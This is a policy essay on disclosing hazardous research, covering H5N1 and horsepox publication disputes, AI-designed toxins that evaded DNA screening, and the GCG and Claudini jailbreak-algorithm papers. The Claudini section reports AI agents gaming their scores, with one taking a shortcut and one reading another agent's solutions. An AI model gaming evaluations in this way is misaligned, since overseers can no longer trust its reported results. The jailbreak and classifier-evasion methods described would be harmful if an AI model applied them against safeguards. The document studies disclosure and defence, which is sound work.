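US law did not prevent researchers from posting results like these online themselves, but the Dutch government believed that its export rules gave it more control over publication. On 7 March 2012 the health minister told parliament that sending detailed information about the virus outside the European Union required an export permit, according to *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012), a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

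Governments use these export rules to stop the spread of weapons technology, and the EU version exempts fundamental research. Fouchier said his work was fundamental and at first planned to publish without a licence, which could have meant up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity specialist, observed in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) that Fouchier had at other times described the work as a way to prevent or treat bird flu. That description does not entirely fit his claim that the work was fundamental. Fouchier eventually applied under protest and received the licence in April.

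The Erasmus Medical Center went to court anyway, because it objected to the principle that scientists need a licence to publish. On 20 September 2013 a district court in Haarlem sided with the government. In the summer of 2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling on procedural grounds. The judges held that the lower court should never have heard the case, because Erasmus had received the licence it asked for and so had nothing to complain about.

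The appeal court therefore did not decide whether the research was fundamental or whether the government could demand a licence for a scientific paper. Van der Bruggen reported a common view that researchers still had to apply for a licence. Anyone who wanted to challenge the requirement would have to go to court before applying, and might wait years to publish. A paper in a Dutch journal might not count as an export, even though readers abroad could read it within minutes. It was also unclear whether a scientist needed a licence to give a conference talk or send an email.

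Export control, which came up again in 2026 over the AI model Claude Fable 5, was a poor fit for this dispute. It governs where goods and information may go, but the dispute was over whether to publish the details of Fouchier's paper at all. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences proposed a permanent commission that scientists could consult at any stage of a project. The government declined in October 2014, saying its export control and biosecurity offices already had the expertise. Van der Bruggen objected that neither office was independent.

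The Netherlands had adopted a voluntary code of conduct on biosecurity in 2007, but this had not settled the matter either. Fouchier had sat on the code's advisory board and believed that his experiments complied with it. Van der Bruggen thought this was less strange than it looked, because the code was meant to make scientists think about misuse and did not specify which experiments were acceptable.

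### Surveillance, misuse and accidents

The main argument for publication was preparedness. Laboratories that knew which mutations mattered could look for them in birds and raise the alarm early, and vaccine makers could choose their strains accordingly. The virologist Vincent Racaniello also argued that unknown scientists with a fresh view often do the best experiments (Zimmer, 2011, *should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill*). An approved list of recipients would probably leave such scientists out.

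NSABB's dissenters doubted that the benefits would come soon. Wild viruses might evolve differently from the laboratory ones, and focusing on the published mutations could distract people from more important changes. Surveillance was also too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

Later events gave some support to both sides. In 2012 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiled an inventory of worrying genetic changes so that laboratories could check new H5N1 samples against it. But the virus spread among American dairy cattle in 2024 largely through milk and milking equipment, a route that experiments on airborne spread could not have predicted. It had probably been circulating in the herds for months before anyone identified it.

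No known attack has drawn on either paper. This is only weak evidence that publication was safe, because few groups have ever had both the skill and the desire to cause a pandemic, and a single such group would be enough to cause one.

Within a few years the debate had shifted from terrorism to laboratory accidents. In 2014 the CDC disclosed that one of its laboratories had accidentally contaminated a milder flu virus with H5N1 and sent it to another laboratory. That October the US government stopped funding new experiments that might make influenza and two coronaviruses more dangerous, and it lifted the pause in December 2017. Publication affects the risk of accidents only indirectly, by encouraging other laboratories to extend the work. Running an attack algorithm against a chatbot cannot release a virus, so the argument about accidents applies poorly to AI safeguards.

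### Horsepox and the problem of a reusable method

The bird flu dispute was mostly about particular mutations in one virus. In January 2018, a paper in *PLOS ONE* raised a different worry. In *Construction of an infectious horsepox virus vaccine from chemically synthesized DNA fragments*, Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, a virus that had apparently died out in nature, from about $100,000 worth of DNA bought from a commercial supplier. A company that hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine paid for the work.

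Horsepox is not a serious threat to people, but smallpox, a close relative, killed hundreds of millions in the twentieth century. WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and only two laboratories, in the United States and Russia, officially keep samples of the virus. Its genetic sequence has been public since the 1990s. Critics feared that the horsepox method would help someone make smallpox without access to the samples in either laboratory. Removing details specific to horsepox would not have helped much, because the danger lay in a procedure that people could apply to a different virus. In that respect, the horsepox paper is more like a general attack algorithm than the bird flu papers are.

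Evans replied that experts already knew such synthesis was possible. Other scientists had made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, although its genome is far smaller. His critics answered that demonstrating the approach on a large poxvirus removes doubt that it works and saves time for anyone who tries it next. Both claims are plausible, and the two sides disagree mainly about how much the paper would help someone make a dangerous virus.

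Two other journals had rejected the paper. *PLOS ONE*'s committee on dual-use research, which can be used for good or harm, decided that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks. Gregory Lewis, then a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, asked in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* whether this was a case of the "unilateralist's curse". If several people can each release something, the most optimistic one decides for everyone, even when most of the others think it is too dangerous. The two rejections don't prove that this happened, since journals also reject papers for ordinary scientific reasons.

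Lewis, Millett, Sandberg and colleagues developed a more general account in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2019). They start from the difference between materials and information. A laboratory can protect a dangerous virus with locks, inventories and checks on staff, but these can't contain a method that a journal has already published. They recommend thinking about the hazard before doing the work, and then asking how much uplift the new information would give to well-meaning people and to malicious ones.

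They also advise choosing the form of release that puts malicious people at the greatest disadvantage. In one of their cases, Californian researchers described a botulinum toxin in 2013 but withheld its gene sequence, because they believed it was a new type with no available antitoxin. Later tests showed that an existing antitoxin worked against it. Withholding made sense there because the sequence was hard to guess and there was a definite remedy to wait for, an effective antitoxin, but neither condition clearly held for the bird flu papers.

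The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term "information hazard", distinguished the danger of specific data from the danger of a general idea, and both from the danger of drawing attention to something already public. NSABB tried to withhold the data on H5N1 while releasing the idea that it could spread between mammals. The dispute over censorship then drew far more attention to the papers than they would have had without it. The horsepox paper was harder to divide into data and idea, because much of the concern was about the news that the method worked.

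DNA suppliers can make the method harder to misuse by checking what customers order. According to Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes* (2026), a list for its researchers, screening requirements for buyers and sellers took effect in April 2025, seven years after the paper. A replacement rule gives federally funded laboratories until July 2027 to start buying only from suppliers that comply.

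### American policy after the bird flu papers

On 29 March 2012, the first day of NSABB's second meeting, the US government issued a policy for reviewing federally funded work on certain dangerous pathogens and toxins while the research was still under way. It added rules in 2014 and 2017. In May 2024 it combined them all into a single policy covering research that others could readily misuse and research that might make a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. Institutions had to identify these projects and plan how to reduce the risks, including how to communicate the results.

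The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order suspending federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a biological agent more harmful. The order also required officials to replace the policy within 120 days, but they took more than 14 months.

The United States Government (2026) issued the replacement on 20 July. It bans federal funding for research that could have serious consequences for society and is likely to produce any of seven outcomes, which include making an agent more transmissible, changing which species it infects and recreating an extinct one. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier rules centred on a limited list of pathogens, whereas the new policy is based on the possible consequences of the research. Fouchier's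 and Kawaoka's experiments would probably fall under the ban today. The horsepox project might also meet the definition, but the funding ban would not cover a Canadian laboratory using private money.

The new policy is much milder on publication. If a journal asks authors to identify research of this kind, they must describe their precautions and any conditions their funder set on releasing information. Editors "could consider" a stricter review than usual. Institutions must avoid releasing information that would compromise national security. The policy lists an "information hazard" among the possible harms of research but does not define the term. It also creates no system for sharing withheld details, though NSABB had called for one 14 years earlier. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the health department's preparedness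 agency, adds that the government does not intend to impede researchers' ability to publish.

The government has therefore moved most of its control to the stage before an experiment begins. This avoids a dispute over a finished manuscript, but it depends on people recognising a dangerous result in advance. Fouchier's group was surprised by its own result, and because this can happen, the policy asks researchers to keep reassessing their work, and to stop and report within 24 hours if it may meet the definition of dangerous research. The policy mostly does not restrict purely computational research, even when scientists use software to design new biological agents, although a group of agencies will monitor developments in AI.

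Critics think the policy's wording is too vague to predict how officials will apply it. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, warned that the policy could be too loose or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news article. Gigi Gronvall, one of Lewis's co-authors, thought it would discourage infectious disease research in general. About half of the 40 projects the government paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology said the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

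Much depends on the instructions each funding agency writes. One part of the policy gives agencies 120 days to write them and another gives 180, so they are due in either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. Harvard Medical School's list, which has entries up to 16 November, still showed NIH's instructions as pending and the projects as paused.

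## AI-designed proteins that evade DNA screening, 2023 to 2025

Managed access of the kind NSABB asked for in 2012 did not appear until October 2025, when *Science* published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, by Bruce Wittmann, Tessa Alexanian and colleagues. They had used freely available AI tools to redesign dangerous proteins, and the software that screens DNA orders failed to recognise many of the redesigned versions. The same method worked on many proteins, which makes it biology's closest equivalent to a general attack algorithm.

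### What DNA screening does

A scientist who wants to study a protein usually orders the DNA that encodes it from a company, which makes the DNA and ships it within days. Because some DNA encodes toxins or parts of viruses, many companies screen their orders. Software compares each ordered sequence with a database of known sequences and flags the order if the best match is dangerous. Staff then check that the customer has a legitimate reason for ordering it. Many customers do. Vaccine developers, for example, need DNA from dangerous pathogens.

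More than 40 companies and organisations in 10 countries coordinate these checks through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group. Their software is good at recognising known threats and close variants, as *Beyond sequence similarity* explains, but it can miss a hazardous sequence that does not resemble a known one. A protein's function depends largely on its shape, and two quite different sequences can produce similar shapes. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares the redesigned proteins to a paraphrased sentence, which has new words but the same meaning.

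### What the tests found

In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wanted a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He and Wittmann, a Microsoft scientist, used a computer to design thousands of variants of the plant toxin ricin. They asked two large DNA makers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies (IDT), whether their screening would catch the variants, and it caught almost none.

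The full study covered 72 proteins. Sixty-two were toxins, most of them under export controls, and ten came from viruses. The team ran more than 70,000 variants through four screening tools. They used software to predict each variant's structure and score how likely it was to work like the original, without making any of the proteins.

The tools' results differed widely. According to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, one flagged only about 23% of the variants, and detection of ricin variants sometimes fell to zero. Most of the toolmakers then upgraded their software, which raised average detection to 72%. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a December 2024 preprint by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, gives a figure of 97%, but only for variants scored as more likely to work. If the scores are right, the second figure is more useful,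 because missing a toxin that doesn't work does little harm.

A later laboratory study, *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, 2025), cast some doubt on the scores. It tested redesigned versions of harmless proteins and found that variants with the right predicted structure did not necessarily keep their activity. The design tools of the time could not reliably produce a protein that both worked and evaded screening, and finding out which ones worked took a lot of time, skill and money. The method therefore probably gave an attacker less help than the screening results suggest, though this finding applies only to the tools available in 2025. Horvitz and Diggans worked on both this study and the original.

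### The private repair

Twist and IDT were the first outsiders to learn of the problem, because Horvitz and Wittmann needed them for the tests. Microsoft approached their chief executives and chief scientists directly. Horvitz and Wittmann then showed their paper to a few trusted contacts, some in government. Greg McKelvey, then a White House biosecurity official, read it at the workshop in October 2023 and told Horvitz that he probably shouldn't distribute it, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025).

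Horvitz took advice from Microsoft's security staff and formed a response group modelled on the computer emergency teams set up after the Morris worm. Its members had to decide whom they could safely tell. Jacob Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, which makes screening software, argued for including anyone who already had the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours. He said there was "no point in trying to erect a door behind them". The group came to include people from two other makers of screening software, Battelle and Aclid, and from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Swiss non-profit that maintains a free screening tool.

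In a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann recalled that all the major screening platforms had a fix within a week or two. That fix was for ricin, so the group extended the tests to the other 71 proteins to see whether it worked more generally. The confidential work took ten months. Around July 2024, the group told IGSC's members worldwide about the flaw, how to fix it and where to get the updated software.

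Publication took much longer. The preprint, which omitted many of the details, came out in December 2024, and the *Science* paper followed in October 2025. Wittmann said the team had spent between a year and a half and nearly two years deciding what to publish and how.

On average, the updated tools still missed about 3% of the variants most likely to work, and a much larger share of the rest. An attacker needs only one variant to get through, but would not know in advance which ones were toxic. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* reports a further test on short fragments of the redesigned sequences. Two of the four updated tools detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA) without further changes, and the other two improved after an upgrade.

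### How managed access works

The researchers asked government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts what to publish, and got contradictory advice. Some wanted everything public so that others could check the work and build better defences. Others thought the potential harm was so great that nobody should share such information. According to The Tech, *Science* turned down the first manuscript because its description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. The peer reviewers wanted some of the details that the researchers had withheld.

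Horvitz proposed that an outside body hold the sensitive material and vet each request for it, and he took the idea to IBBIS. IBBIS was headed by Piers Millett, who had co-written *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, and Alexanian was its technical lead. *Science* accepted the arrangement. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, this was, to the company's knowledge, the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access to hazardous information.

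To decide what to withhold, the authors asked what someone could do with each item and whether releasing it would add to the risk, given that the design tools were already public. As a result, they restored much of what they had left out of the preprint. They divided the remaining material into three tiers:

| Restricted material | How it might help an attacker |
|---|---|
| The redesigned protein sequences | Saves the work of generating them |
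| The sequences with the screening results for each | Also shows which ones the software missed |
| The code | Provides the whole process ready to run |

Applicants give IBBIS their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes secrecy terms. Alexanian said the process should admit most people, including those who lack a recognised institution but can explain why. IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons, which they can contest.

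Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the arrangement permanently, following the model of a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford University. Under the rules, IBBIS can release material once it is no longer dangerous, and another organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. In 2012, no organisation had this role for the bird flu papers.

### Where it could fail

Managed access can't stop someone from discovering the same thing independently. The original work used public tools, and Beal assumed, in the rule about whom to tell, that some experts could repeat it in hours. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, notes that openly available protein design tools have almost no safeguards. Withholding the code therefore mainly hinders people who lack the skill to rebuild it. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes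 vetting users of the riskier design tools, which would address the problem earlier but do little about tools that people have already downloaded.

A slow committee would mostly hold back honest researchers. Specialists could recreate the data while they waited, so delays would most hurt newcomers, whose fresh ideas Racaniello had wanted to protect in the bird flu dispute. IBBIS's independence is also open to question, because it decides who may examine a study that one of its own staff co-wrote and that tested software of the kind it maintains. Giving reasons for each refusal helps, but a sceptic may still want the decision made by someone with no connection to the paper.

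The restricted files from 2023 are in an archive with a permanent endowment, which few researchers could afford. The endowment does not cover coordinating the next repair. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium (SBRC), which IBBIS hosts, would do that work, and its more than 30 member organisations include every major maker of screening tools. In a funding appeal, SBRC said it had money only until the end of 2026 and asked for between $162,500 and $539,800 for another year.

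The most serious gap is that some companies don't screen, or don't screen well, and even a perfect patch doesn't help if a company never installs it. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* describes adoption as limited and cost as a major barrier. In May 2024, Edison, Toner and Esvelt reported that 36 of 38 companies had been willing to supply DNA from which a laboratory could have rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus. Twelve of them belonged to IGSC. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* recounts that the consortium called the study misleading because the companies knew the orders came from people connected with prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. If so, the test is weaker evidence of how they would have treated a stranger.

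Screening may be useful without being universal. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that roughly 80% of commercial providers would have to screen to reduce the risk meaningfully. This would work partly by deterrence, since an attacker would not know which companies to avoid. GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* calls for American law to require both screening and records of each order, so that investigators could trace a sequence that got through.

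Many specialists regard the repair as temporary. The 2023 method started from proteins already known to be dangerous, but newer tools can design a protein to perform a given function, and the result may resemble nothing in a database. One outside expert told the Science Media Centre that predicting such hazards would be a significant challenge. James Diggans of Twist, who also chairs IGSC, wanted the study repeated every six months because its design tools were already two years old when the paper came out.

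Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi report in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* that SBRC's members have since used the disclosure process for other possible flaws, including one from a study of toxins split into parts. They say the consortium now has data-sharing agreements for such cases and is setting up a permanent working group. They also point out that flaws in screening software, unlike most software bugs, tend to affect several tools at once, so telling one company is rarely enough. Alexanian called the access scheme a pilot in 2025 and said that IBBIS was already discussing similar arrangements with other holders of hazardous data.

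### Which conditions hold for AI safeguards

Fixing the flaw privately worked because there were few defenders and the researchers could find them. Four toolmakers could write the fix, and one industry group could tell most of the large DNA companies about it. The leading AI developers are also few and easy to identify, but nobody can list everyone who runs an open-weight model. AI also lacks an established equivalent of SBRC, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse.

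The DNA companies also had a fix they could install. AI developers can deploy a fix more easily, because they can update the classifier on their own servers without waiting for dozens of customers to act, but it is harder for them to write one that lasts. Someone attacking a chatbot learns within seconds whether a jailbreak has worked and can try again, perhaps thousands of times. To test a disguised toxin, an attacker has to order from a company that may check who they are, wait for the DNA, and then do difficult laboratory work to learn whether the protein is toxic. An attacker can therefore exploit a 3% failure rate much more easily in a chatbot than in DNA screening.

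Managed access itself would be easier to copy, because the material behind an attack on AI safeguards divides similarly into the jailbreaks, the record of which models they worked on, and the program that generates them. But IBBIS took charge of the restricted files after the screening companies had installed their patches, so a leak would now do limited damage. If developers had no fix for an attack algorithm, a leak from a similar archive would give attackers a working method.

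## GCG (2023) and Claudini (2026): attack algorithms published with their code

In July 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, the Center for AI Safety and Google DeepMind published a general attack algorithm for language models and its code, although no developer had a lasting fix. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) named the algorithm Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG automated the search for jailbreaks, which people had mostly written by hand until then.

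### How well GCG worked

GCG searches for a string of text, often close to gibberish, that makes a model comply when a user adds it to a harmful request. It needs to read the model's internal calculations, so in practice it is run on open-weight models. The search is slow. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) report in *HarmBench* that finding one string for a small model took about 20 minutes on a high-end chip. GCG got Vicuna, a small open-weight chatbot, to produce 99 of 100 harmful behaviours.

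The strings also worked, to varying degrees, on closed models whose internal calculations the researchers could not see. They sent 388 harmful requests to five of these models and counted how often each one complied:

| Model | Request alone | Request with GCG strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 66.0% |

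The right-hand column counts an attack as successful if any one of four strings worked, which favors the attack. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which may be why strings that worked on it also worked on OpenAI's models. The strings almost never worked on Claude 2, though the researchers got past it in some cases by adding an extra step.

### A few days' notice

Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before they published. The notice was short; Metz (2023) reported in the New York Times that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI heard about the method "earlier in the week". The researchers then released the paper, the code, the test requests and some of the strings. They held back other strings to limit misuse, but this can only have hindered people who couldn't run the code. Zou and colleagues pointed out on the project's website that the method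 could create a virtually unlimited number of attacks.

A longer embargo would have given the companies more time, but they probably still wouldn't have found a fix. Zico Kolter, a co-author, told the Times that there was "no obvious solution". Researchers had spent nearly ten years trying to stop similar attacks on image recognition systems, without success.

The paper's ethics statement gave two main reasons for full disclosure. The first was that the technique was easy to implement, resembled earlier ones and "ultimately would be discoverable by any dedicated team". The second was that handwritten jailbreaks were already widespread, so the extra harm was small for the time being.

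The claim about rediscovery is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Other researchers had tried to automate jailbreaks and reported that they could not do it reliably. In one test on Vicuna, the best earlier method succeeded 25% of the time and GCG 88%. GCG was therefore a real advance over other automated attacks, even if the techniques it combined were familiar. The argument about existing jailbreaks is stronger, because someone who wanted a harmful answer from a 2023 chatbot could usually copy a prompt from the internet instead of using GCG.

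That argument weakens with time. The ethics statement itself predicted that the risks would grow as people gave language models more freedom to act on their own, and the code would still be public by then.

### Blocked strings and a working method

The companies blocked the published strings, but the algorithm could still produce others. Fast Company, citing Wired, wrote that the companies had had time to block the exact attacks in the paper, but not such attacks in general. Kolter sent Wired new strings that worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and said, "We have thousands of these."

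The method still worked five months later. In a talk that December, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Kolter (2023) asked ChatGPT for a tutorial on hot-wiring a car. ChatGPT refused, then complied when Kolter added a string. Kolter didn't know whether the instructions were correct, and a jailbroken model's answer can be useless. Kolter thought the companies had done little more than filter out the exact string that had appeared in the press.

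OpenAI may have tried a broader defence. Kolter said the strings had stopped working on ChatGPT about two months before the talk, when the chatbot began to stop partway through answers and refuse to continue. He suspected that OpenAI had added a model to check the answers, then removed it because it disrupted ordinary use, but he could not confirm this. If so, OpenAI had a partial defence and decided that it prevented too little misuse to justify the disruption.

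Kolter's group had also just shown how quickly a general attack algorithm can be used against a new safeguard. When Meta released Llama Guard, a classifier that judges whether a conversation is safe, the group ran GCG against it the same day. They found a string that made it rate anything as safe. Meta replied that it had not been trying to stop this kind of attack.

Kolter still thought it had been right to publish. A chatbot that explains how to hot-wire a car does little harm, but companies were starting to build the same models into systems that read emails and web pages from strangers. Kolter wanted those companies to know about the weakness before they relied on the models. Such a warning can help people decide where to use a model, even when its developer cannot fix the weakness.

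### GCG as a standard test

Researchers soon began using GCG to test their defences, but their results were hard to compare at first. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different test procedures in earlier papers, and showed that one overlooked setting, how long the model's answer could be, could change an attack's measured success rate by up to 30%.

They responded with HarmBench, a public benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours with a fixed procedure for scoring attacks. They used it to test 18 attack methods, including GCG and a set of handwritten jailbreaks, against 33 models and defences. No attack worked well on every model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. Larger models were no safer than smaller ones from the same family. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes HarmBench as a remedy for fragmented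 testing and especially useful for training models repeatedly against new attacks.

Mazeika and colleagues, the team behind HarmBench, tried this kind of training themselves. They ran GCG throughout the training, so that the attacks kept changing as the model learned to resist them. Earlier researchers had trained a model to refuse a fixed list of attacks, with little success. After the HarmBench training, GCG succeeded against the model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, then one of the most robust open-weight models. The training took 16 hours on eight high-end chips and seems to have slightly reduced the model's general ability. The model scored 6.0 on a test of conversation, compared with 6.5 for a similar model.

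The result is good evidence that defenders can benefit from an attack algorithm in ways they cannot from a list of its outputs. A redacted paper with a few sample strings would not have been enough for this experiment. The result is weaker evidence for releasing the code to everyone, because Andy Zou and Zifan Wang worked on both GCG and HarmBench and would have had the algorithm anyway.

The trained model also gained much less protection against attacks that worked differently from GCG, including some in which another language model writes the jailbreaks. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that developers may need to train against several kinds of attack at once. They released their code and data after removing potentially harmful details from the test requests. They acknowledged in their impact statement that the work could inform more sophisticated attacks.

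### Defences that passed old tests

By 2025, researchers had published many defences that scored very well against known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 of them against attackers who adapted to each defence. Researchers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12, but most failed more than 90% of the time against the adaptive attackers. The team included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

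Some of the defences were against jailbreaks, and others were against prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, to turn it against its user. They relied on quite different ideas:

| Type of defence | Examples | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
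| Training against known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta SecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Classifiers | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90%, except PIGuard at 71% |
| Checks that depend on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Over 80% for Data Sentinel; 76% for MELON, or 95% if the attacker knew its design |

Old tests can be misleading. Meta SecAlign let through 2% of the attacks in a benchmark's fixed set, but when Nasr and colleagues searched for new attacks against it, 96% succeeded. The model had learned to recognise the kinds of attack in its training, which a real attacker has no reason to use.

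Running a published algorithm does not necessarily solve this problem. Many researchers had run GCG unmodified, with little computing power, and treated its failure as a sign of safety. Data Sentinel's creators included GCG in their tests and reported almost no failures, but a different automated attack got past the defence in every case. Publishing GCG had given defenders a common test, but some relied on it too much. Nasr and colleagues argue that evaluators can try hard to break a defence and fail, but that no test can prove it robust.

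The study also casts doubt on how much GCG helped attackers. Nasr and colleagues describe automated attacks of this family as slow, expensive and still unreliable, and say that expert humans routinely outperform them. They held a competition with more than 500 participants, who broke every defence they faced. On a selection of the same tasks, the team's automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time. In 2025, then, a determined attacker could often do better by hand than with a published program, though a program is easier to run many times.

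These success rates do not directly measure the risk to a commercial chatbot. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. Some of the attacks against classifiers also used the classifier's confidence score, which a company might not reveal. A person who sends thousands of suspicious requests to a commercial service may also lose their account. The team accepts that classifiers are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

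Nasr and colleagues concede in their ethics statement that people could misuse the attack algorithm, but argue that "not publishing these results would be more dangerous" because, without strong public tests, companies would go on using defences that only look robust. The results support publishing the findings, since 12 sets of reassuring figures turned out to be wrong, but they are weaker evidence on how much of the method had to be public. Nasr and colleagues could have reported the failure rates and shared the details only with the people who built the defences, though everyone else would then have had to take the figures on trust, and the next defence might have repeated the mistake.

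### Claudini: agents that design attack algorithms

GCG automated the writing of jailbreaks, but people still had to invent the algorithms. In *Claudini*, first published in March 2026 and later revised, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues automated part of that work too.

The researchers gave an AI agent, a model that can write and run programs over many steps, more than 30 published attack algorithms and the results each had achieved. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6, working through Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. It repeatedly wrote a new algorithm, tested it on a computing cluster and studied the result, but it wrote no jailbreaks itself. The researchers could step in if it got stuck or cheated, and they evaluated the finished algorithms on tasks it had not seen.

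In one experiment, the agent tried to defeat GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight classifier from OpenAI. The researchers tested the agent's best algorithms on 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to the March version, these algorithms got up to 40% of the requests (16) past the classifier, while GCG and three other published algorithms got at most 10% (four) past it. The exact rates are uncertain because the sample is small, but the improvement is large.

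A second experiment tested whether the agent could find algorithms that worked more generally. The agent developed them by attacking three small open-weight models to make them produce random sequences of text. The researchers then used the algorithms against a version of Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The best one succeeded on all 50 test cases, although the agent had not used that model or task during development. The attack only had to make the model print one harmless word, so the result shows that the algorithm could control the model's output, not that it could extract dangerous knowledge.

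The size of the improvement depends on how well the existing methods are tuned. Panfilov and colleagues initially reported a 56% success rate on this task for the best existing method. The later version of the paper reports 82% for a published algorithm after an ordinary optimisation program tuned its settings. The agent's algorithm still did better, but a good part of the gap in the first version came from poor tuning of the existing methods. Panfilov and colleagues urge researchers to tune old attacks before claiming that a new one is better.

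They also compared agents built on different models. The table shows how far the best algorithm from each was from forcing a small model to produce the chosen text, with lower numbers being better:

| Source of the algorithm | Practice targets | New targets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5, without its shortcut | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |
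| Best published algorithm, tuned | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| Best published algorithm, untuned | 3.78 | 4.02 |

The scores varied a lot between targets, so the small difference between Claude and Kimi means little, and GPT-5.5's lead over the tuned algorithm on new targets is also uncertain. Kimi's result matters most for publication because Kimi K2.6 is an open-weight model, released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Even if Anthropic and OpenAI stopped their own models from doing this research, an attacker could download Kimi, which does it about as well.

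The agents still needed supervision. After about 95 attempts on OpenAI's classifier, Claude stopped finding real improvements and began to game its score, for example by searching for lucky starting points. This improved the score but not the attacks on new requests. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found a shortcut that gave it an excellent score without a better attack, and the researchers had to tell it not to use the shortcut. Someone who left an agent to work alone might therefore end up with an algorithm that scored well but failed in use.

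### Starting without the library

To examine how much the library helped the agents, Panfilov and colleagues removed it and let agents start from GCG alone. These agents still had internet access and could look up the published methods. The test can therefore help show how much it matters to have the methods collected and ready to run, but not what agents would have achieved if nobody had published them.

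In the run that began from GCG alone, the GPT-5.5 agent noticed that a Claude agent was using the same computers, read Claude's latest solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers therefore had to stop the run and resume it from an earlier point.

The runs with the library show the same reliance on existing work. The agents mainly combined ideas from published algorithms, and most of their later versions only adjusted the settings. In the attack on OpenAI's classifier, Claude merged two published methods, neither of which had beaten the classifier more than 10% of the time. All its later versions built on that combination, including the one that succeeded 40% of the time. Panfilov and colleagues saw no fundamentally new algorithm, although they thought some of the tricks for escaping dead ends were new.

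Agents have made it much easier to improve an attack. In the second experiment, Claude's sixth attempt beat the best result from 100 rounds of ordinary tuning on each of 25 published methods. If an agent can produce a better algorithm in a few days, withholding that algorithm will only briefly keep others from finding something similar. But the agents built almost everything from methods that people had invented and published. A researcher who withheld a new idea might slow the agents down, because these agents did not come up with one themselves.

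Whether to withhold an algorithm would then depend on where it came from. Hiding a recombination of public methods would achieve little, but a new principle may be worth protecting, at least until defenders have had time to respond. The uplift from a single paper also becomes harder to judge. A weak attack may seem safe to publish because it rarely works on its own, but later become part of a much stronger one. A reviewer would have to consider what an agent could make by combining the paper with everything already in the library.

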